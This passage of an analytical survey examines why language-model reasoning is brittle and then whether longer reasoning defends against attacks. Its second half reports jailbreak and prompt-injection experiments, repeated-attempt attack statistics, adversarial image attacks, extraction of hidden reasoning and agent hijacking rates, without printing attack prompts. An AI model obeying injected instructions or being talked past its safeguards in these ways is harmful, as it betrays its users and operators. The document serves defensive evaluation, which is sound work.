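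Bender and Koller limit this argument to systems trained on form alone. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs linked to text, or from data that marks how one sentence relates to another. They also discuss a model that is trained on Java programs but never sees one run. Colleagues objected that public Java code contains unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to interpret those tests would have "partial grounding".

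*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. People with bodies and senses wrote the training text, so their contact with the world has already shaped it. A model that has never seen a colander can still learn from this text that water runs through one. Philosophers can dispute whether this borrowed knowledge amounts to meaning, but judging a model's reliability requires knowing how often that knowledge fails.

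### Data without causal beliefs

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) think causal theory is what language models lack. They argue that people form beliefs about what causes what and then act to test them, while a language model predicts text from past text. They estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years. Developers trained the models of early 2024 on about 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times as many. Felin and Holweg reason that if children can say new things after so little exposure, they must be adding something that isn't in the data.

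One of their thought experiments involves a language model trained in 1633 on everything written by then. Nearly all the astronomy in its training data would put the Earth at the centre, so the model would dismiss Galileo. It would also be more likely to accept astrology, which the respected astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

Another example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The Wright brothers believed otherwise, divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments that produced new evidence. Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the available data a "data-belief asymmetry" and consider it essential to discovery. (Kempt and Lavie use the same phrase more loosely, for the difference between statistical and human reasoning.)

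Felin and Holweg connect this to brittleness through puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, and the contestant then does better by switching. Felin and Holweg report that models fall well below human performance when the wording of such puzzles changes slightly, and take this as evidence that models repeat the language of reasoning without reasoning.

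The evidence for missing grounding fits other explanations equally well. Suppose the doors in the Monty Hall problem are made of glass and the contestant has picked the car. A model that still recommends switching may lack any causal understanding of glass, or it may have read the standard puzzle thousands of times but never the glass version. Asking it separately whether people can see through glass would help distinguish these explanations. If it answers correctly, it had the relevant fact but failed to use it.

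### A proof of impossibility

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a formal proof that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning the computing resources it needs grow impossibly fast. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

Their proof treats building AI as learning from examples that pair situations with behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) objects to what the proof assumes about those examples. The proof lets them come from any probability distribution that a reasonably fast program can sample from, but its conclusion is about human behaviour. Some of these distributions are hopeless to learn, such as one in which the right response to each situation depends on a secret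 encryption key. Human behaviour may have regularities that make it far easier to learn, and a proof about arbitrary distributions can't rule that out.

Even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't help explain brittleness. It would apply equally to a robot with eyes and hands that learned from examples, so it would give no reason to expect ungrounded systems to be worse than grounded ones.

### How Kempt and Lavie interpret the models

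Kempt and Lavie agree with Felin and Holweg that models lack the experience from which people form causal expectations. But they see models correcting themselves, and they doubt that a difference from human thought is enough to show what models can do. They consider three interpretations.

The first is fuzzy reasoning, in which statements are true to a degree. For example, "he is tall" might be 0.7 true of a man whose height everyone knows, which is different from a 70% probability that he is over 1.80 metres tall. On this view, a model's reasoning is vague because it lacks perception and common sense. This explanation might fit medical or legal judgements, but it doesn't explain why models also fail on sums whose terms are exact.

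Hidden symbol manipulation is a bolder interpretation, in which the model works internally with something like symbols and the reasoning trace puts that process into words. Kempt and Lavie don't rule this out, but they consider it implausible for much of what models do now, because a model would have to map its own computations onto language very precisely.

They prefer the view they call simulated reasoning. If reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, then behaviour is enough to qualify as reasoning, and successfully imitating how someone thinks a problem through is a kind of reasoning. People often reason this way too, using rules of thumb whose basis they have never understood.

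This is why Kempt and Lavie reject the "stochastic parrot" metaphor, which Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced in 2021 for systems that recombine language without understanding it. Parrots don't learn from their own output, whereas reasoning models use what they have written to improve an answer. Kempt and Lavie also worry that people who think of a model as a parrot may underestimate it, which leaves them more exposed to its risks and less inclined to demand regulation.

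Kempt and Lavie still argue that the models' reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step can spread through everything after it and a model without common sense can't check whether its conclusion is plausible in the wider situation. The first point has little to do with grounding, since errors can spread through any sequence of dependent steps, and reasoning models often recover from them. The second is closer to the grounding argument, but Kempt and Lavie support it with reasoning, not experiments. They also concede that if models become as reliable as causal reasoners, the lack of causal beliefs may no longer be enough to explain the difference.

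### From "ungrounded" to "brittle"

Missing grounding is not enough to make reasoning brittle, because some ungrounded reasoners are not brittle. A pocket calculator is one example. Scorpion Maidu, the conventional planning program in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, is another. It is a pure symbol manipulator of the sort Harnad had in mind, and random names did not change its score. Grounding does not guarantee robustness either, since irrelevant details in a word problem mislead some children and adults who have had plenty of contact with the world.

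Kempt and Lavie could reasonably reply that a planning program has exact rules, while a system that learns from examples needs something else to keep it from going wrong. But that reply turns their claim into a comparison, that the better-grounded of two similar learned models should be less brittle. This version is testable, and it has to be weighed against other explanations for the same failures.

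Brittle reasoning could have causes other than missing grounding, such as narrow training data, the splitting of words into tokens, or irrelevant text that dilutes a model's attention. The words of a trace also may not carry the computation that produces the answer, in which case sensible words wouldn't guarantee sensible results. Several experiments have examined this last possibility by giving models meaningless traces.

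### Traces that help without meaning anything

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and outputs whether any three add up to zero when only the last digit of each column's total is kept. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because both columns of 75 + 22 + 13 add up to 10.

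With 12 strings in the list, models that answered immediately scored 66%, which is close to guessing, while models that had a row of dots before the answer scored 100%. The dots contain no information, but each gives the network another place to compute, so it can process different pairs of strings at different dots at the same time.

The models needed special training to benefit from dots. Half their training examples had real written steps, none of which depended on an earlier one. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered at once. The same was true, in eight runs out of nine, of models trained on steps that built on each other. In theory, a transformer given a polynomial number of dots is still limited to TC⁰, just like one that answers at once, while the same number of real steps can take it beyond TC⁰.

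By 2026 some large models could use filler text without being trained to. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions that they had to answer without writing out any working. Adding dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 72% when it had to add a number to a remembered fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. The gain was much smaller when it had to recall two facts and add them, and a third large model, Qwen 3 480B, didn't improve on the addition tasks.

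Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values from the models' internal activity at the filler positions. To test whether the models used these values, the researchers copied the activity from one question into another. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is limited support for the idea of hidden symbol manipulation, at least on tasks with clear intermediate values. But when the model wrote out real working, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it, so the written working was closely connected to the computation.

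Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace has to be about the right problem. Their group includes Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, whose earlier work on planning also questioned what a chain of thought contributes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned from correct traces of a standard search algorithm, A*. Others learned from the same traces shuffled among the mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path and the record of a search through a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path:

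| Mazes in training | Traces in training | New mazes of the same type | Cave-like mazes from another generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Loops allowed | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on shuffled traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones in every row, even though the shuffled-trace models never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. Reinforcement learning weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. In the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

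The shuffled traces probably act like dots, giving the model room to compute but no information about the maze. They may also remove a source of error, because a model trained on irrelevant traces learns to disregard them. A model trained on correct traces learns to depend on what it has written, so one mistake in a search thousands of tokens long can spoil the path. This difference would explain the better results on unfamiliar mazes, though Valmeekam and colleagues don't establish it. They found that mixing a small proportion of shuffled traces into the training data lowered accuracy, and they infer that consistency matters more than correct content.

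This result is hard to reconcile with the grounding argument, because training on traces about the wrong maze, which have no connection to the problem, made the models less brittle. Still, a small model that writes search records differs greatly from a large one that reasons in English. Fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results, but on the same kind of puzzle.

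*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests that the written tokens play an important part in producing a model's answer but don't faithfully explain how the model reached it. The tokens seem to matter more on hard problems, where the errors that Jia and Mu inserted did much more harm than on easy ones. Missing grounding therefore explains odd behaviour on easy tasks better than it explains failures on hard ones.

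### Telling the causes apart

These explanations overlap, and one failure can have several causes. But they predict different patterns, so a tester can often separate them:

| Suspected cause | Where it predicts failures | Experiment to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Missing grounding | Questions about how things behave in the world, above all in situations nobody has written about | Train matched models on the same text, with and without linked images or physical interaction |
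| Narrow training data | Rare combinations and unlikely answers in any subject, including pure mathematics | Add more varied text and no new senses, then test combinations that are still missing |
| Splitting words into tokens | Typing errors, scrambled letters and unusual spacing | Rearrange the same text so that words stay whole, or retrain on single characters |
| Limits of attention | Long prompts and prompts with distracting material | Delete the irrelevant text, or block the model's attention to it |
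| Words that don't carry the computation | Right answers after wrong steps, and wrong answers after sound ones | Alter the trace, or replace it with filler, and see whether the answer changes |

Most of the failures in earlier sections belong in the lower four rows. Missing grounding can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much worse on the vertical snake than on the horizontal one, since the problems and the model's grounding were the same in both cases. The string puzzles of Zhao and colleagues involve shifting letters, which requires no knowledge of the physical world, and a tiny number of extra text examples repaired a total failure on them.

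Brauer and colleagues found another failure of this sort in DeepSeek V3. When the model gave a wrong total for two remembered facts, both facts were usually readable in its internal activity, but their sum was missing. For example, when asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it could have 74 and 6 available and still not produce 80. Physical experience with tungsten would have done little to prevent this error, because the model had already recalled both numbers and failed to add them.

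The experiment in the grounding row is the hardest to do properly, because training a model on captioned images gives it extra data as well as a link to the world, and either could make it more robust. One of Bender and Koller's thought experiments could serve as a control, though they didn't intend it as one. In it, a model sees a large amount of text and many photographs, with nothing to connect them. A tester could compare a model trained that way with one that sees the same photographs next to matching text. If only the second is less brittle, the improvement comes from the connection between the text and the photographs.

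### Everyday physical common sense

Missing grounding is most plausible as a cause when a question depends on how ordinary objects behave. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites separate studies of counting, premise order and physical reasoning. Grounding might well matter for physical reasoning, but it is hard to see why a lack of senses would make a model sensitive to the order of two premises.

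Bender and Koller told GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that someone was being chased by a bear and had only some sticks. It continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots respond to such requests with relevant advice, so they have at least a working substitute for whatever GPT-2 was missing. But this is little evidence of how they would handle new situations, because their training data is full of advice about bears and probably includes Bender and Koller's paper.

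Some of the gains since then came from models that read only text. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, solved over 40% of the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues wrote, while GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but its developers also used images, so its score can't show what text alone achieves. The tasks also state the rules for moving objects, so they test whether a model can follow physical constraints, not whether it already knows them. Everyday common sense depends heavily on unstated rules.

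A small test can help show whether missing grounding is the cause. The tester first asks the model an invented question: "Ana fills a colander at the kitchen tap and carries it up two flights of stairs. How much water does she have at the top?" The tester then asks separately whether a colander holds water, and finally repeats the full question with a reminder that colanders have holes.

If the model fails even the separate question, it lacks the fact, which could be because of missing grounding or gaps in its training text. If it answers the separate question correctly but needs the reminder to get the full question right, it has the fact but fails to use it. Failing even with the reminder suggests a problem with the reasoning itself. Only the first outcome clearly supports the grounding explanation, and even then a few added sentences about colanders might fix the failure. A tester could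 blame missing grounding rather than narrow data only after finding that text about many objects doesn't help the model with new ones, while linked images or physical interaction does.

### Whether a verifier supplies grounding

If an outside check can provide grounding, as perception and action can, a verifier seems to qualify. But a proof checker manipulates symbols according to their form, so Harnad might compare it to a Chinese dictionary, which defines symbols only by other symbols. Bender and Koller's broader definition allows language to be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and file systems, and they count unit tests as partial grounding for code. A program that runs a model's code or checks its proof provides the same kind of link between what the model writes and what follows from it.

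By that standard, the original argument already doesn't apply to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers, because they no longer learn from form alone. This training also answers part of Felin and Holweg's complaint, since a model that tries a proof, fails and tries another produces evidence that wasn't in its training text. The hypothetical model of 1633 could only count opinions about the planets, but it could have checked a geometric proof no matter how many writers had denied the theorem.

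The proofs of late 2026 are a good test of this explanation. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that computing the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof checker. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that earlier that month an AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speedups, on the third day of a run.

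Felin and Holweg wrote in 2024 that language models couldn't create new knowledge "beyond random flukes", although they allowed that future systems might be different. These results are new knowledge, and their length makes luck a poor explanation. If a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a model that never corrects its mistakes must get each step right about 99.3% of the time to succeed in even one attempt in 1,000. Real systems do correct mistakes, so the figure is only illustrative, but a system that merely imitated the style of mathematics would not come near it.

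The proofs are weaker evidence about brittleness. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000, and if a checker rejects the failures, the public sees only the success. Success on a single attempt is more informative, and Quanta Magazine describes an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem "in one shot" in May 2026. But one success on one wording doesn't show whether the model would succeed if somebody rephrased the problem.

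The timing of the check also matters. A verifier used during training changes what the model learns, and one used during a search can steer the model away from dead ends. A check of the finished proof shows people that the result is correct, but it comes too late to guide the model or make it better grounded. Even then, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the theorem people care about. This is a much smaller version of the old grounding problem, and human mathematicians still help solve it. In a post on the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, Aaronson (November 2026) reported that the proof had a Lean certificate and that experts had also gone through the argument and understood it.

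Most subjects offer no comparable check. In mathematics, a correct proof settles the question, and a computer can verify one quickly and with little computation. No similar test can confirm that a diagnosis fits a patient, that an apology will calm an angry customer or that a request for chemical information is innocent. Feedback may arrive months later or depend on people who disagree. Kempt and Lavie expect the lack of common sense to do particular harm in subjects like these, which involve people.

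Some habits learned with a verifier, such as rechecking earlier steps, may still transfer. The skill of combining string operations, for example, transferred to a task whose basic operations the model already knew. A model that has learned to check algebra may also check a safety judgement more carefully, but the extra checking won't help if it doesn't know what makes a request dangerous. Developers therefore need to test safety judgements directly, on cases that people have labelled, because correct proofs don't show that a model makes those judgements well.

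## Using longer reasoning as a defence against attacks

Even rare failures matter when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 2% chance of getting past it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$P(N) = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^N$$

which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. To keep the figure for 100 attempts below 5%, the safeguard would have to fail no more than about once in 2,000 attempts.

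One proposed defence is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. This needs no new training and no knowledge of the attack, and developers already offer reasoning length as a setting.

### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation assumes that all forbidden requests are equally likely to get through. Suppose instead that half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each request now get only 49% of the requests through. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, further attempts gain the attacker nothing.

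In real systems, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder reports that in a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

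Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests that an attacker breaks at least once is then about

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many attempts shrink the share of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was. A smaller $\alpha$ means slower progress for the attacker. (The paper says the opposite at one point, but this is what its formula implies.)

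This method used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler estimate was off by 12 points, mainly because it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

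*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the formula and argues that very resistant requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies. If so, the formula would eventually underestimate the attacker's chance of success, so predictions far beyond the tested number of attempts are risky.

Neither model allows for attackers who learn from failed attempts, or for providers that suspend accounts after several suspicious requests.

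Marking errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, an attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if it never does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model assessed the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

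### OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They requested different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models used. They didn't train the models to resist these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

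In the simplest test, the prompt contained a maths question and a marked block of text that the model had been told to ignore. The attacker could write anything inside the block. For "What is 74 + 98?", the right answer is 172, and the attacker tried to get 42, the right answer plus one (173) or seven times the right answer (1,204). Other tests were closer to real use:

| Task | What counted as a successful attack | Effect of more reasoning |
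|---|---|---|
| Maths with a block of hostile text | The attacker's chosen wrong answer | Success fell towards zero |
| Answering a question from a web page with hidden instructions | The model writes "COMPROMISED" | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks | A harmful answer | Clear improvement |
| Forbidden requests that the attacker may rephrase freely | Information that a grader counts as harmful | Little or no improvement |
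| Photographs altered to mislead image models | The wrong label | Success fell from 46% to 39% |

Longer reasoning sometimes raised an attack's success rate before lowering it. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, a model that reasoned very little was also protected, because it couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. With somewhat more reasoning it could, and the attack worked more often. With even more, the success rate fell towards zero.

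Zaremba and colleagues attribute the poor result on rephrased requests to ambiguity. Attackers often found a harmless-sounding version of a request, and answering it might not have broken OpenAI's policy even though the grader counted the answer as harmful. One such answer described in general terms how people had plagiarised academic work. This explanation is plausible, but it limits the usefulness of the result, because few real safety policies are as clear as an instruction to ignore a marked block of text, and a model doesn't learn what an unclear rule forbids by thinking longer.

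The company also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from 20 successful prompts, so its standard error is roughly a fifth of its value. The differences among the middle levels could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the lowest and highest is probably real. Still, the highest level only about doubled the number of attempts needed, a much weaker defence than on the maths tasks, where attack success rates were near zero.

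A long trace is not in itself a sign of safety. At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of traces than on those of median length. These long traces seemed to contain unproductive loops. Difficult attacks may cause both the long traces and the failures, so this doesn't prove that longer reasoning made the attacks succeed.

### Why image attacks were harder to resist

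The altered photographs came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images designed to mislead Google's Bard. Small changes to the pixels make a model misidentify an object that a person would still recognise. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why reasoning helped so little. To resist an attack, a model has to apply an instruction such as "ignore small distortions" to its input. If the attack has already corrupted the model's reading of that input, longer reasoning starts from the wrong information.

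One example uses an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird. Three image models described the picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to identify its subject from each description alone. The unprotected model described an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. A lightly hardened model described a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" both times. A heavily hardened model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude answered "redshank" after brief reasoning but "American coot" after longer reasoning.

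All three were versions of the open model LLaVA, and they differed in how much adversarial training they had received. In adversarial training, developers alter images to cause errors and train the model to handle them correctly. For the lightly hardened model, they changed each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 and trained only the part that reads images this way. The heavily hardened model saw changes of up to 8 levels throughout its training on images and instructions.

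The researchers asked each model for the colour, shape or texture of an object in four pictures. An attack program with full access to the model altered each picture in small steps, by up to 64 levels per pixel, until the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The security instruction told the model to trust a written description of the object over the image if they conflicted. The table shows the average number of steps before the attack succeeded, so higher numbers are better:

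| Hardening | No security instruction | Instruction given once | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The instruction doubled the work needed to break the heavily hardened model but made little difference to the other two. However, repeating text in a prompt gives the model more to process without letting it work through a problem the way reasoning does.

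In a separate test, a picture contained hostile text, and the security instruction told the model to describe everything except the text. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to write the attacker's sentence. After 300 steps, adding the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the heavily hardened model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the lightly hardened one. For the unprotected model, the loss was 2.0 without the instruction, and the attack succeeded outright with it. These figures are averages of only two runs, and the researchers had written the beginning of each model's answer. When they didn't, the instruction had little effect.

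McDonald and colleagues also returned to Attack-Bard to test actual chains of thought:

| Model | Accuracy on altered images, no chain of thought | With chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no hardening | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| LLaVA, light hardening | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| LLaVA, heavy hardening | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.5 points |
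| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion parameters | 13.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 points |

The two larger models chose from 1,000 labels and LLaVA from 30, so their accuracies aren't comparable. The paper says that only hardened models gained significantly, but this depends on a strict significance threshold of 0.01. The unhardened LLaVA's p-value was 0.04, and with 200 images, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 could easily be chance. The larger models' results are better evidence, because neither model was hardened and their size did not make up for that.

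The closest match to OpenAI's experiment used InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it much more accurate on the altered images, but only after the researchers had lightly hardened the part that reads images. Given a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

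### The link to distribution shift

McDonald and colleagues see these results as distribution shift. An altered image is unlike anything in an ordinary model's training data, and adversarial training makes such images more familiar. A model that knows both security instructions and altered images may be able to combine them, even if it has never seen them together. Zhang, Dong and colleagues made a similar argument about new questions with familiar steps.

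Unusually, the researchers could set the size of the shift in advance, which strengthens the experiment. When they reduced the largest allowed change from 64 brightness levels to 16, the lightly hardened model became much harder to break. Breaking it took 18.8 steps without the instruction and 27.2 with the repeated version. The gain from the instruction more than tripled, from 2.5 steps to 8.4, but as a proportion it grew only from 37% to 45%, so the smaller shift mostly made the model harder to break even without the instruction.

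Text has no comparable scale, so the theory is harder to test on jailbreaks. The theory could explain why OpenAI's models did well against hostile instructions in ordinary English, which resemble their training data. But Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that fed the model artificial inputs unlike any real text, which ordinary users can't do. More reasoning still helped on nearly all the maths tasks, although the strongest versions of the attack remained effective. So a model may benefit from reasoning about some inputs very unlike its training data.

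### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, a paper for a workshop on language-model security, compared reasoning and ordinary models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. They ran 35 attack tests, each three times per model. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others. That small gap hides large differences between types of attack:

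| Type of attack | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Hostile text added to the end of a request | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes for computer terminals | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malicious software | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Harmful scripts for web pages | 33.1% | 4.4% |

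The overall result depends on the mix of tests, 17 of which were role-play jailbreaks. If each of the seven attack types counts equally, the average success rate is 44.4% against the ordinary models and 45.1% against the reasoning models, so the reasoning models' small advantage disappears. The two types with the largest increases had only one test each, and their results differed between model families. The automated search succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek's ordinary model and 81.5% against its reasoning model, while for Llama the rate fell from 48.1% to 25.9%.

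The paired models also differed in more than reasoning. For example, Qwen's ordinary model specialized in programming, and the two Llama models had different sizes and came from different companies. The comparison may help someone choose between these particular models, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning on security.

### Changing how long one model reasons

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and varies only the length of its reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made a model answer when it reached the limit, and added "Wait" to keep it going if it stopped early.

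With more reasoning, most models got better at ignoring injected instructions and protecting a secret in their prompt. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. The prompt gave the models a clear rule, which was not to follow other instructions in the data. On openly harmful requests, extra reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it was allowed to reason. This matches OpenAI's finding that more reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule but does little to help it follow a less clear safety policy.

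Wu and colleagues then checked the reasoning as well as the answer for forbidden content. By this measure, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resisted about 90% of injected instructions with the shortest reasoning and under 20% with the longest. They explain the decline with the same mathematics as repeated attempts. If every token has at least a small chance $p$ of being forbidden, a trace of $L$ tokens contains a forbidden token with probability at least $1-(1-p)^L$.

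Checking for forbidden content anywhere in the reasoning trace partly guarantees that longer reasoning will look less safe, because a longer trace can add such content but can't remove what is already there. The researchers acknowledge that a model that writes out an injected instruction and then rejects it has done nothing wrong from the user's point of view. The trace is dangerous if it contains a password or harmful information and the attacker can read it. Hiding the trace reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

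Hiding the trace also doesn't help if the model can act while still reasoning. When Wu and colleagues let models write simulated tool calls in their traces, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000 tokens. The models had no real tools, so this evidence is preliminary. Other researchers have published attacks that use long reasoning to get past a model's safeguards.

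Later tests show that the benefit varies widely. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, used harmful requests whose purpose was hard to recognise. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, though going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning. The reasoning traces suggest that part of the improvement came from recognising harmful intent more often. This may be why reasoning helped here but not on openly harmful requests, whose intent is already clear.

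The gains were much smaller against an attacker trained specifically to break the model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as an agent handling tasks such as online shopping and software projects:

| Reasoning effort | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

High effort prevented only about one in ten of the attacks that succeeded at low effort. On the software projects, single attack attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low. The researchers trained the attacker only against medium effort, so an attack designed for high effort might do even better.

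In at least one recent case, there was no sign that reasoning made an agent safer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking turned on. Separate safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, and turning thinking off brought it to zero across all 129 test environments, though that last difference is tiny.

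### When extra reasoning is worth its cost

Extra reasoning pays for itself if it prevents more expected damage than it costs. If $q$ is the share of requests that contain an attack, $d$ is the reduction in the attack success rate, $L$ is the average loss from a successful attack and $c$ is the cost of the extra reasoning per request, the condition is

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. If reasoning is billed at that rate, an extra 10,000 tokens costs $0.40 per request. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains an attack. If the extra reasoning lowers the attack success rate by 40 points, as it did for QwQ-32B, it saves money when a successful attack would cost more than $1,000. With the 1.8-point reduction for GPT-5.6-Terra, the loss would have to exceed about $22,000. Longer reasoning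 also slows responses, though better answers to ordinary requests may offset some of these drawbacks.

Longer reasoning is most useful when a model has a clear rule, can read the input correctly and is about to do something hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files. Using it only for those steps avoids spending extra compute on every message. It is a poor choice for unclear policies, where the rule should be rewritten first, and for hostile images that the model hasn't been trained to handle. If the model can call tools during its reasoning, something outside the reasoning should check each call before it runs.

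A buyer should ask the supplier for:

- attack success rates at each reasoning setting on sale, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with the share of scenarios broken at least once
- results against attackers who adapted to this model and this setting, not just a collection of known attacks
- separate results for each kind of use, with and without other safeguards
- the method of judging success, and how often people agreed with it
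- results that count unsafe tool calls and leaks during reasoning as well as bad final answers
- the over-refusal rate, cost and response time at the same settings.

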